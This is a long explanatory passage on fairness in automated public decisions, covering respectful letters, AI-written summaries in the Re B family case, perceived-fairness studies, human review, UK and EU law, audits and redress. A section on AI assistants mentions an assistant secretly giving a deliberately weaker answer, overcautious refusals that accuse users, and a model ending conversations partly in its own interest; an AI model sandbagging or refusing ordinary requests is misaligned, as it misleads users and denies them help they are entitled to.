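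An interpretable model also provides only one of the three kinds of explanation reliably. Rudin's list predicts an arrest for any man aged 18 to 20, whatever his record. A 19-year-old who received a longer sentence because of it would have a complete and faithful account of what produced the prediction. He could also work out that the list would not have predicted an arrest for a woman of his age with the same record. He still wouldn't have a justification, because nothing in the list explains why he should spend longer in prison for being 19 and male.

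## Telling the person, and treating them with respect

An agency can have true reasons for a ruling and still tell the claimant about it in a way that baffles or humiliates her. Suppose the benefits agency has now got everything right and only has to tell the claimant. It has accepted that £900 of the money was for train fares and cut the debt to £935. An official has decided that she simply forgot to report her wages, so there is no penalty.

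### Five parts of a respectful letter

Respect consists in large part of things an agency can do or leave undone. The table compares two letters about the same debt.

| Part of respectful treatment | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | We have identified an overpayment of £935 owing to undisclosed employment income. | You need to pay back £935. Your employer paid you £1,700 in wages that you did not tell us about. Our rules say you must repay 55% of that. |
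| Acknowledging her account | We have considered your representations. | You told us that three payments of £300 were for train fares. Your receipts show that you are right, so we have not counted them. |
| No insinuation beyond what the agency found | Benefit fraud is a criminal offence. | You told us that you forgot to report your wages. We accept that, and there is no penalty. |
| Time to take it in | Recovery will commence immediately. | You do not need to do anything today. In six weeks we will start taking £19 a week from your payments. |
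| A named place to turn | (Nothing) | If you think we have made a mistake, or would like someone to go through this with you, call Ruth Cole on the number below. She has read your file. |

Everything in the first letter could be true, and apart from the six weeks' grace, both letters ask for the same thing.

The agency could test whether its letter is in plain language by asking 40 claimants to read it and explain it in their own words, since counting long words won't show whether people understand it. If 36 of them know how much they owe but only 19 know when the deductions start, the agency should rewrite the sentence about the deductions.

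Acknowledging her account means telling her what difference it made. A good summary of her letter isn't enough, since a language model can write one even if the letter had no effect on the ruling.

The sentence about fraud is harder to judge, because the agency may print it on every letter to deter people. But a claimant who reads it just below a finding about her own wages will probably think the agency is accusing her. The agency could put the warning on the application form instead, where it's clearly meant for everyone.

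An agency controls when a claimant hears of a ruling against her and when it takes effect, and both matter. An automated system might finish a case at two o'clock on a Saturday morning and email her at once, even though nobody will answer the phone until Monday. Waiting until Monday to send the email would spare her a bad weekend, but would be wrong if she needed the answer to decide whether she could pay her rent. Giving her six weeks before the ruling takes effect would let her find advice and rearrange her bills.

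### *Re B*

In *Re B* (2026), Judge Hesford of the Family Court in Chester and Crewe used AI to help with this part of her job. The case concerned a two-year-old girl whose skull was fractured when she was eight months old. The council wanted to place her for adoption. Both her parents have learning difficulties, and a psychologist had put the mother's reading age at about 11 and the father's at about eight. Hesford decided that one of them had caused the injury, but she couldn't tell which, and she did not find that it was deliberate.

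Her judgment has 145 numbered paragraphs, which neither parent could be expected to read. With the lawyers' agreement, she had a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot produce two summaries for the parents and their intermediaries, who help people communicate in court. One was in simple prose and the other in bullet points. All the lawyers called them "immensely useful". Copilot wrote only these summaries and had no part in the decision, according to Solicitor News' *Family judge uses AI to explain ruling to parents with learning difficulties*.

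Judges have written simple judgments before. The Transparency Project, a charity that tries to make family justice clearer, lists several examples, including one that Peter Jackson wrote in 2016 for a mother with learning difficulties and her children. The next year he wrote another as a letter to a 14-year-old boy. Writing this way takes time and some talent, so AI's main benefit may be that parents in ordinary cases could get the same help. In Legal Futures' *Court simplifies ruling for parents with learning difficulties in AI first*, Jackie O'Sullivan of the charity Mencap welcomed the summaries because legal jargon can bewilder people with a learning disability.

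The prose version does several things well. A section called "What the parents said" includes the father's belief that he might have blacked out while holding his daughter. Another explains that the case isn't over and the court still has to decide where she will live. The summary also explains the phrase "pool of possible perpetrators", which the parents would hear from their lawyers.

But some of the summary's wording is harsher than the ruling. The council had accused the parents of domestic abuse, mainly because of a push and a thrown shoe, both before the girl was born. Hesford found "simply no evidence" to support the accusation. In the summary, this became "not enough evidence to prove serious domestic abuse". A parent could easily conclude that there had been some evidence, or that the judge believed some milder abuse had happened.

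The summary also gives a different account of what was wrong with the girl's care. Hesford found that one parent had handled her without reasonable care. According to the summary, the care was not good enough because something serious had happened and the parents had not properly recognised or dealt with it. Hesford had criticised the delay in going to hospital, but she thought the parents' learning difficulties might explain it. In the bullet-point version, she did not find that either parent was "definitely guilty". Family courts don't decide guilt, and "definitely" suggests that she thought one of them probably was guilty.

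Another difference comes partly from the judgment itself. Hesford was satisfied in one paragraph that nobody had injured the girl deliberately, but in her conclusion she was only "not satisfied" that anyone had. The summary follows the more cautious version and adds that the court "could not be sure" either parent meant to hurt her.

A lawyer could spot these differences by reading both documents, but the father could not. A mistake in the simple version is therefore more likely to mislead him than a mistake in the full one. The Transparency Project welcomed the summaries but said a human needs to check them. The checker can compare every finding in the full ruling with the matching sentence in the summary, paying particular attention to accusations the judge rejected.

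Much of the respect in *Re B* came from people, before Copilot was involved. Under the court's ground rules, the lawyers had to speak slowly, and the parents could have a 15-minute break every hour and visit the courtroom beforehand. Hesford also declined to treat the father's inconsistent answers as lies, because she thought he had been confused and was doing his best to help.

### Whether a machine can respect anyone

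A program can do all five things in the table. It's less clear whether a claimant who gets the second letter from a program has been respected, or only treated as a respectful person would treat her.

One view is that respect has to be an attitude. Someone who respects a claimant recognises that she has a claim to be taken seriously, and lets this limit what he does to her. A system that doesn't recognise this can't respect her, however good its letters are. We seem to care about this attitude in people. If a claimant learned that an official had written her a perfect letter and then told his colleagues that all claimants were liars, she would feel insulted, even though the letter hadn't changed.

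But it's hard to see how anyone could legally owe her an attitude, since nobody could check whether the official had it. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes Waldron's description of law as governing people with respect, "as though they had a view or perspective of their own to present". This mostly describes conduct. An agency can treat someone as though she has a view by asking for it and changing its ruling when she is right. On this account, the official's rudeness is a fault, but he has still given her what he owed.

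A machine can easily meet the judicial oath's requirement to act without ill will, but this doesn't show the person much respect, because even a parking meter has no ill will.

The respect might instead come from the people who run the agency. Someone who builds a ramp beside a flight of steps shows regard for wheelchair users he'll never meet, and the ramp doesn't need any attitude towards them. Managers who pay to test their letters on people who struggle to read show similar regard for claimants. But their reasons matter. If they would drop the clear wording once it led more people to challenge rulings successfully, they are probably trying to keep claimants quiet.

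An agency's regard for claimants in general seems enough when the ruling is about a debt, since the claimant mainly needs the agency to take her seriously. It's less satisfying when the ruling is about her character, because it doesn't mean that anyone has considered her in particular.

### Sympathy from a machine

Suppose a claimant mentions that her mother died, and the system begins its reply, "I was so sorry to read about your mother." If the system feels nothing, that sentence might be a lie.

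A defender could say that the condolences are only good manners. People sign letters to strangers "yours sincerely", and a call-centre worker who says sorry to her fortieth caller of the day may feel nothing. Hardly anybody takes these phrases to express what the speaker feels. A letter that ignored the death and went straight to the £935 would also seem cold.

But a convention is harmless only if both sides understand it. Someone who is lonely, or who has difficulties like those of the parents in *Re B*, might believe that her loss had moved the system. The call-centre worker can at least feel sorry for a caller, and on some days she probably does.

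Telling the claimant that a machine wrote the letter would help, but a sympathetic letter might still influence her. Chen and colleagues describe older research in which people applied social rules to computers even though they knew the rules didn't fit. People rated a computer more gently when the computer itself asked for the rating, and they favored computers that flattered them.

This matters if sympathy makes people less likely to object. Suppose the agency's letters overcharge 50 people by £495 each. If 20 of them would challenge a neutral letter but only 15 would challenge a sympathetic one, five more people would pay money they don't owe, £2,475 in total, and the agency might see only that complaints had fallen.

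Nobody knows whether AI systems could have feelings, so a system that told her it felt nothing might also be claiming too much. It's safer to write things that are true either way, such as "You told us that your mother died in April, so we will wait an extra month before we take any money." This acknowledges the death, and the extra month helps her more than a condolence would.

The agency can also apologise for its own mistakes. "We are sorry that we counted your train fares as wages" is a good apology if someone responsible for the case has decided to make it. The clearest deception would be to put Ruth Cole's name under a message of sympathy that she had never read, because the claimant would wrongly believe that another person had thought about her.

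### What people say is fair

The American psychologist Tom Tyler has studied why people accept decisions that go against them. He found that they care about the procedure as well as the result, and four things seem to matter most. People want a chance to tell their side (voice), a decision-maker who applies the rules without bias (neutrality), polite and dignified treatment (respect), and signs that the decision-maker is sincerely trying to do right by them (trustworthy motives). People who think a procedure was fair are also more willing to obey the law.

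Most of the evidence about AI concerns perceived fairness, which is how fair people say a procedure was, not how fair it actually was. Chen and colleagues ran two of the larger experiments. In the first, 1,710 Americans read about a decision against a man called John Smith. He was refused a refund on a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether it was possible to follow how the decision was reached. The second experiment tested only the bail case, with 5,086 participants. In both, participants rated fairness on a scale from 1 to 7.

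| Change to the procedure | Effect in the first experiment | Effect in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can follow how the decision was reached | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, an algorithm that offered both a hearing and a clearer decision scored about the same as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". The comparison favors the algorithm, because a human judge can also hold a hearing and explain her decision, and people then rate her higher than the algorithm.

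The experiment gives only weak support to the idea that people care more about having a human judge when the ruling condemns someone. The gap between human and algorithm was 0.35 points for the camera and 0.56 for a possible 15-year prison sentence, but the difference between those gaps could easily be chance.

Chen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John, and whether he felt able to voice his arguments. In the second experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12%, and voice for only 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that nobody can fully test. They suggest the gap might shrink as people come to trust machines' accuracy, but participants had already read that the algorithm was highly accurate, and many apparently weren't convinced.

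People don't always prefer a human decision-maker. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) mentions a survey in which students thought an algorithm would handle university admissions more fairly than a committee. It also cites an experiment in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that few of the local police were Black. A machine may seem more neutral to people who expect humans to be biased.

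Their own experiment tested how much human involvement people want. They recruited 1,598 Americans online and described decisions about where police should search people, which students a school should admit, and where refugees should live. Participants didn't learn the outcomes. They gave the highest fairness ratings, 5.20 out of 7 on average, when an official always did her own analysis and also used a computer's. An official working without a computer scored 4.89, and a computer working alone scored 4.64.

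In the fourth version, the official could overrule the computer but usually followed it. This version scored 4.84, not significantly different from the score for a human working alone. Adding an official who rarely looks at the file may therefore make a procedure seem nearly as fair as a human decision, though it does little for most of the people affected. The sample was unusual, since 63% of participants were men and more than three-quarters had at least a four-year degree.

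In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested how giving reasons for a decision affects how fair people think it is. The 4,250 participants, chosen to resemble the German population, each read about a refugee's request to move, a mother's application for a daycare place, and a student's application for a master's degree. The decision had either an official's signature or a statement that it was fully automated. Some participants saw no reasons, and the others saw one of four kinds. The table shows how much each kind raised the average fairness rating on a seven-point scale, compared with no reasons.

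| Reasons given, with the daycare example | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty: we followed the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule: places depend on capacity at the centres you chose | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Counterfactual: you might have got a place if you had considered centres further away | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Cause: the centres you chose are full | +0.82 | +1.22 |

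Reasons about the person's own case helped most, especially when a machine decided. They cut the gap between human and machine from more than 0.4 points to about 0.2, and in the university case the gap almost disappeared. A machine that gave the cause of its decision scored about 0.6 points higher than a human who gave no reasons. These results are good evidence that people want to know what happened in their own case.

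The first row is more worrying. The mother learns nothing from being told that the agency followed the regulations, yet this sentence raised ratings nearly half as much as a real reason did for a human decision, and about a quarter as much for an automated one. An agency that wanted only better ratings could therefore improve them somewhat without giving people a real reason.

### A game with real penalties

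In these studies, participants judged what happened to imaginary people. Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, had people play a game in which they could lose real money. In each round, four players received 200 points each and chose how many to put into a shared fund. The experimenters increased the fund and divided it equally, so the group did best if everybody gave everything, but each player gained by holding points back. Anyone who gave less than 200 was punished, and could choose whether a computer or a fifth player carried out the punishment.

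In one version, the computer and the human followed the same fixed table, under which a player who gave 100 points lost 95. A second version added a harsher table, under which that player would lose 150. The computer picked a table at random, while the human could choose. In the third version, players didn't know how severe the penalty would be. People who had held back a lot tended to prefer the computer when the penalty was uncertain. Perhaps they expected a person to be angry with them, although the preference alone can't show this.

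Players generally thought penalties from humans and computers were about equally fair, except when the human could have chosen the harsher table but picked the milder one. Players then thought losing 95 points to the human was fairer than losing 95 points to the computer. This fits the idea that people value being spared by someone who could have done otherwise.

The stakes were small, since 95 points were worth about €3.50 and the experimenters paid out only one randomly chosen round. The computer also used only a table and a random draw, so the result may not apply to a language model that reads a player's excuse and replies to it.

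### Being satisfied and being treated fairly

The algorithms in the other experiments existed only as descriptions. Chen and colleagues told people in the hearing condition that the algorithm could assess John's credibility and emotions, which few agencies could honestly promise about a real system. They also collected participants' answers in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. Someone who has since spent months talking to one might trust an AI judge more, or might trust it less after seeing the chatbot invent things.

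A larger problem is that people can be satisfied with an unfair procedure. Suppose the agency tests two letters. The first is friendly and well explained but gives the mistaken amount of £1,430, and claimants rate it 5.3 out of 7. The second is blunt but gives the correct amount, £935, and they rate it 4.6. Claimants who don't know about the mistake have no reason to rate the first letter lower. If the agency went by ratings alone, it would choose the letter that overcharges people by £495.

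This is a particular risk with language models, because they can produce warm, fluent letters for almost nothing. An agency might find it much cheaper to improve its letters than its decisions. Because people are more willing to accept a ruling that seems fair, better letters could prevent some of the appeals that would have revealed the mistakes.

Perceived fairness still matters. A claimant who feels humiliated has been harmed even if the debt is correct, and she may be too frightened to claim money she is entitled to next time. But the agency should also check the rulings independently of the ratings. It could have officials re-examine 500 cases and compare the ratings from people it had overcharged with those from everyone else. If both groups gave an average rating of 5.1, the ratings could help the agency judge its letters but not whether it had got the debts right.

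### When an assistant says no

The most common rulings by AI systems are probably refusals by assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The person refused usually loses very little, so she is owed much less than someone denied benefits, but she is still owed some of the same courtesies.

Suppose a mother finds an open packet of paracetamol on the floor and asks an assistant how many tablets would be dangerous for a toddler. An assistant that replied "I can't help you harm a child" would be accusing a frightened parent of planning a crime. If it won't give a number, it should say so briefly and tell her to call the emergency services or a poisons helpline straight away.

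The companies' published rules come close to this. Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. It should also direct people to emergency services when someone's life is at risk. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what Claude talks about, but can't switch off these protections. Under OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, models should assume that users mean well unless there is reason to think otherwise, and should not lecture them.

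Anthropic's rules also forbid Claude to give a deliberately worse answer while pretending to do its best. This may be the most important courtesy, because a user who gets a secretly weakened answer doesn't know that she has lost anything. If Claude refuses openly, she can rephrase her question, ask a friend or try another assistant.

Neither company promises a full explanation every time. That is often reasonable, since explaining exactly what triggered a refusal could help someone get around it. But if the assistant has misread a harmless question, a short reason would let the user correct the mistake. For example, if the assistant tells a woman who has forgotten her own password that it can't help with getting into someone else's account, she can explain that the account is hers.

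Assistants can sometimes end a conversation too. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models this ability in its chat app, for rare cases when a user remains abusive after the model has tried to redirect the conversation. The model is not supposed to use it when someone may be about to hurt themselves or another person. The user can't continue that conversation, but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message.

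Anthropic let its models end abusive conversations partly in case the models have interests that abuse could harm. If they do, a model that ends such a conversation is deciding a dispute in which it has a stake, as a shop does when it decides whether to refund a kettle. That seems acceptable here, since the user loses very little and can start a new conversation within seconds. It would be much harder to accept if the model could also close her account, particularly if she relied on it for work.

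## Review, correction and who answers for the ruling

The claimant in the benefits case receives a demand for £1,430 and writes back to say it is wrong. If the agency replies that an official has looked again and confirmed the ruling, she can't tell whether the official spent an hour on her file or only clicked a button. She is owed human review, which means a person with the power, time and information to change the ruling reconsiders it.

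### What a review needs

In Sales's view, an official who relies on an automated system must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must have considered all the relevant data. Otherwise her oversight is only a token gesture. English law already forbids officials to hand their decisions to human advisers. Sales gives the example of a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice.

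Procedures can discourage officials from using the authority they formally have. Suppose an official can confirm a ruling with one click but needs a two-page form and a manager's signature to change it. She has the power to cut the debt to £935, but she will probably make such corrections less often than she should.

She also needs the claimant's letter, the receipts and the bank statements. If she sees only the system's summary, which lists seven payments of wages, she will find nothing wrong with it.

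The time an official has to review each ruling can be measured. Suppose the system drafts 1,000 rulings a day and one official has to approve them. If she works for eight hours without a break, she has 29 seconds for each. Reading a file properly might take ten minutes, so the agency would need 21 officials to read them all. An agency that employs only one has in effect decided that most files won't be read properly.

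Some real reviewers have had even less time. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said the process helped it pay doctors faster.

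The reviewer should also be independent of the first ruling. The US Supreme Court required this of human officials in *Goldberg*, but independence is harder to achieve when a machine made the ruling, because an official who sees the system's figure of £1,430 before she opens the file may look for reasons to support it. The agency could hide that figure until she has entered her own. It also shouldn't tie her pay or targets to how many rulings she confirms.

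### What European law requires

Governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed a right to a human decision, according to *The right to human decision*. This can mean a right to appeal a machine's ruling to a human, a right to opt out of machine rulings beforehand, or a ban on using machines for certain decisions. Many of these endorsements appear in ethics guidelines, which are easier to adopt than to enforce. Europe has binding rules, but they leave gaps.

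Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if the law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would more likely rely on a law that authorises its system. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them.

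The Court of Justice of the European Union closed a loophole in the rule on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a loan applicant known as OQ, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making* (Popescu Ljungholm, 2026) explains that the Court held that a score is itself an automated decision when someone else relies on it decisively. Otherwise, OQ would have had no claim under Article 22 against SCHUFA, and the lender might not have known how to explain the score. The same reasoning could apply if the benefits agency bought fraud scores from a contractor and its officials stopped payments to anyone who scored above a certain number.

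The word "solely" leaves a larger gap, because adding a token reviewer can exempt a decision from the rule. This also weakens the right to an explanation. Popescu Ljungholm credits Claudio Sarra with noticing that the EU AI Act may make this worse. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the person added to provide it may be enough to exempt the decision. Sarra would therefore ask whether that person's judgment was independent of the system, rather than whether a person took part. This seems the right question, and it fits the SCHUFA judgment, in which the score counted as a decision even though the lender was involved.

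Penalties for breaking the rule can be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers complaints to online platforms. It has applied to platforms in general since 17 February 2024, with an exemption for small companies. Someone whose post a platform removes, or whose account it closes, has at least six months to complain free of charge. If the complaint shows that the decision was unfounded, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Software may make the first decision alone, but qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform must not make that decision solely by automated means. This is better than letting the same program review its own decisions. But one supervisor could oversee thousands of complaints, so a trader who loses her account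 still can't be sure that anyone has read her explanation.

### Britain's new rules

Britain kept its own copy of Article 22 after it left the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. An organisation may now let a machine make most significant decisions alone, but it must give people information about these decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health records, so they would matter more for disability benefits than for a wage dispute.

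A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". This wording addresses token human review more directly than the GDPR's. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. But ministers may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that declare whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful human involvement.

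The four safeguards also omit much of what makes a review worth having. The Act doesn't require the person who intervenes to be independent of the first ruling, and it sets no deadline. It doesn't stop an agency from collecting the money while it considers the objection. Ministers could add such requirements by regulation.

The Act's safeguards are weaker for the police and the intelligence services. The police can withhold them for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A decision by the intelligence services falls outside the rules on automation if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, which might be enough even if the human never uses that opportunity.

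The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* brought the new articles into full effect on 5 February 2026. The articles don't apply to earlier decisions that the old safeguards covered. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have also been legally required to handle people's complaints about the use of their data.

How much the new rules help depends on what regulators and courts accept as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. Its November 2026 report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0*, still lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. According to Knights' *What new ICO and CMA guidance means for the future*, the ICO expects reviewers to have suitable training, an understanding of the system's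 limits, and the discretion and authority to alter the decision.

The draft may leave some people unprotected because, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, it excludes systems that only apply rules set by a human, such as a shop's software that declines some types of payment card. A British applicant in the position of Conticelli's restaurant owner, whose application failed on the last page of a government platform, might therefore have no claim under these rules. That would be bad, since a system with fixed rules can misread a form as easily as a more sophisticated one. The draft offers broader protection when a decision, such as freezing a bank account, harms only some people. It encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident they can tell who would be harmed.

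Practice falls well short of the guidance. The ICO talked to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight, as A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026) reports. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In 2026, California took up a ban on firing people by AI alone, which faces the same difficulty because an employer could have a manager approve each dismissal without looking into it.

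### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

A reviewer with enough time can still defer to a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

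Experience helped a great deal, but even the experts got more than half of the scans with bad suggestions wrong. Radiologists train for years to read scans. Officials who check benefit rulings usually have far less training, though deciding whether £300 was for train fares is also much simpler.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require. He also warned that the policies can make it easier for governments to adopt bad systems, because the promise of a human check reassures people.

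People sometimes overrule machines, but they don't always improve the result. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where a risk score came with a recommendation. Judges were more likely to override lenient recommendations for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

Published reversal rates are hard to interpret. The health research organisation KFF reported that private insurers in the American Medicare programme fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of those appealed. These figures, which cover both human and automated denials, suggest that many denials were mistaken, but people presumably appealed the ones they had the best chance of overturning. Nobody knows how many of the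 2.8 million unappealed denials were wrong. The parties in *Mathews* had much the same argument about reversal rates for disability benefits.

An agency can learn more by checking its reviewers directly. Caputo suggests monitoring how fast officials approve a system's recommendations and how often they override them. An official who never disagrees, or who approves files faster than anyone could read them, isn't really reviewing. For the most serious decisions, he would require officials to write down why they agree with the system.

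Override rates alone can mislead. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases and an official changes 5% of its rulings. She may have found every mistake, or she may have changed correct rulings and missed the mistakes. The agency could find out by slipping 50 files with known errors into her pile. If she corrects only 20, the agency should assume that she is missing most real errors too, and check whether she needs more time, more training or clearer files.

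### What appeals miss and audits find

Suppose the agency makes 100,000 adverse rulings in a year and 5,000 of them are wrong. If 10% of the people affected by these errors appeal, and reviewers decide 80% of those 500 appeals correctly, they correct 400 errors, or 8% of the 5,000. The other 4,600 people never get a correction. If each has lost £495, as the claimant did, they have lost almost £2.3 million between them.

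Better reviewers would help less than you might expect, because most of the errors never reach them.

| Change | Wrongly judged people who appeal | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 400 (8%) |
| Reviewers make no mistakes | 500 | 500 (10%) |
| Twice as many people appeal | 1,000 | 800 (16%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 (20%) |

The agency can't work out its error rate from these appeals either. Suppose 2% of the 95,000 people it judged correctly also appeal, which adds 1,900 appeals for a total of 2,400. If all the added appeals fail, the agency reverses one in six of the appealed rulings. A manager might conclude that the system is terrible, or point out that the agency reversed only 0.4% of all rulings. Neither figure is close to the true error rate of 5%.

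A random audit gives a much better estimate of the error rate. The agency picks 1,000 of the 100,000 rulings at random and has officials investigate each one thoroughly. They should find about 50 errors, which would put the error rate at about 5%. The agency could then be fairly confident that the true rate was between 3.6% and 6.4%.

The auditors need to contact some of the claimants and employers as well as reread the files. In the benefits case, the file may not show what the £900 was for, so an auditor who relied on it would probably mark the ruling as correct. If auditors missed one error in five for this reason, they would find 40 of 50 errors and report an error rate of 4% instead of 5%.

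The audit itself corrects only about 50 rulings, far fewer than the appeals do, and a claimant who can't pay her rent can't wait for a random audit to select her file. Unlike an appeal, though, an audit can help people who never complained, because it can show that many errors have the same cause. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors involve expenses that the system counted as wages. Then about 4,000 people in the full 100,000 have probably lost money for that reason, and the agency can look for them.

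### Making appeals and audits cheaper

Caputo, who writes about American administrative law, thinks AI could reduce the cost of both. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact.

Caputo starts with the standard denial letter, which often doesn't tell people what evidence they lacked. A language model could write each claimant a letter that names the missing evidence, then help her with deadlines and forms. The claimant in the benefits case might learn that her employer's confirmation of the three £300 payments would settle the matter. He admits that an agency could misuse such letters to discourage appeals, and that it is hard to separate explaining a procedure from giving legal advice.

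Caputo argues that courts can correct software more effectively than people. Correcting one biased official among thousands does little to improve the others, and perhaps little to improve her, but when a court requires an agency to fix an algorithm, the correction reaches every later case. An agency can also use the results of one audit across many decisions. Caputo therefore proposes "deference to audit", under which courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had tested, monitored and documented its system and obtained independent verification. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw. The auditors would include the agency's own staff and outside government bodies, with a central office for the most important systems.

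The main danger is that a court might apply the presumption to the wrong question. If it relied on a good audit to decide whether this claimant's £900 was wages, it would reject her case based on a statistic about other people.

Making appeals easier could also overwhelm the reviewers. If AI assistants raised the number of appeals from 2,400 to 7,200, and each took half an hour to review, officials would need 3,600 hours instead of 1,200. The agency would be tempted to let a machine filter the appeals, and then people whose cases the machine got wrong twice might never reach a human. It would be safer to let AI approve corrections that favour the claimant and have officials handle every appeal it would reject.

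Caputo says his proposal could fail. It works only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If every new system needs its own equally elaborate audit, agencies will just have added more paperwork. Nobody has enough experience yet to know which will happen.

### Putting mistakes right

Suppose the claimant's mistake comes to light after the agency has taken £19 a week from her for 60 weeks. She has paid £1,140 towards a debt that should have been £935. The agency owes her £205 and must cancel the £290 it has yet to collect, which together make up the £495. If it also stopped her payments for eight weeks and an official now accepts that she forgot to report her wages, it should return the £760 as well.

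Repaying the deductions may not be enough. If they pushed her into an overdraft and she paid £40 in charges, the agency's mistake caused that loss too. The agency should also correct her record and tell anyone who received the old finding, such as a council that deals with her rent, or the mistake could cost her money again.

An agency that apologises should say what went wrong and who accepts responsibility for it. "We apologise for any inconvenience" does neither. Under the Compensation Act 2006, which covers England and Wales, an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence, though agencies sometimes worry that it will count against them in court. When thousands of people have suffered the same mistake, one senior official who understands how it happened can sincerely apologise to all of them in the same letter, but someone who lost her home because of the mistake should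 hear from a person who knows she lost it.

The 4,000 other people with repaid expenses have the same claim to correction as she does. The agency would do better to search its records for rulings that counted irregular payments from an employer than to write to everyone and invite them to apply. If only 30% of the 4,000 replied, 2,800 people would get nothing. If 10,000 rulings matched the search and each took ten minutes to check, ten officials could finish in about 21 working days and would find errors worth £1.98 million.

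Courts are less well equipped to do this. Judicial review in England deals mainly with individual cases, as Sales explains, and the Administrative Court has no formal process for examining claims that involve the same algorithm together. He suggests that judges use test cases or bring related claims together. Where there are signs of a wider problem, he thinks the public body should explain how its system works, because it holds the information. People normally have to bring a claim promptly and within three months. It may take a claimant much longer to discover that a system made the same mistake about thousands of people, so Sales wants courts to extend the limit more readily.

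Judges also have to decide what to do about the old rulings. If a court cancelled all 100,000, it would also cancel the 95,000 that were correct, and the agency might need years to decide them again. Caputo thinks courts should often send the matter back to the agency without cancelling everything, but may have to cancel the rulings if a system has systematically refused people what they were entitled to. Sales would similarly look for orders that give an authority time to put things right without making it scrap an expensive system that generally works. This is reasonable as long as the agency does correct its mistakes. A court could set a deadline for the agency to check the 10,000 files, and forbid it to collect any of the disputed money until then.

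Individual appeals are sometimes too slow. British courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices, largely because a faulty accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. Appeals cleared only some of them, so in 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland if they met its conditions, without requiring anyone to appeal. Some guilty people may have benefited, but Parliament accepted that risk so that innocent people would not have to wait.

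### Why a machine cannot answer for its ruling

Holding someone to account means making them explain what they did and bear the consequences if they did wrong. An AI system can produce an explanation, though it may not be faithful, but it can't bear the consequences. It has no money to repay the £205 and no job to lose, and engineers who retrain it are repairing it rather than punishing it.

Courts hold companies liable even though companies, like AI systems, can't feel shame. Unlike an AI system, though, a company owns property that a court can take, and it acts through people whom others can question, sue or dismiss. A legislature could give an AI system legal personality and a fund to pay claims. The fund might compensate people, but the money would come from someone else. This arrangement would also let the agency treat the mistake as somebody else's and give whoever chose the system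 less reason to choose carefully.

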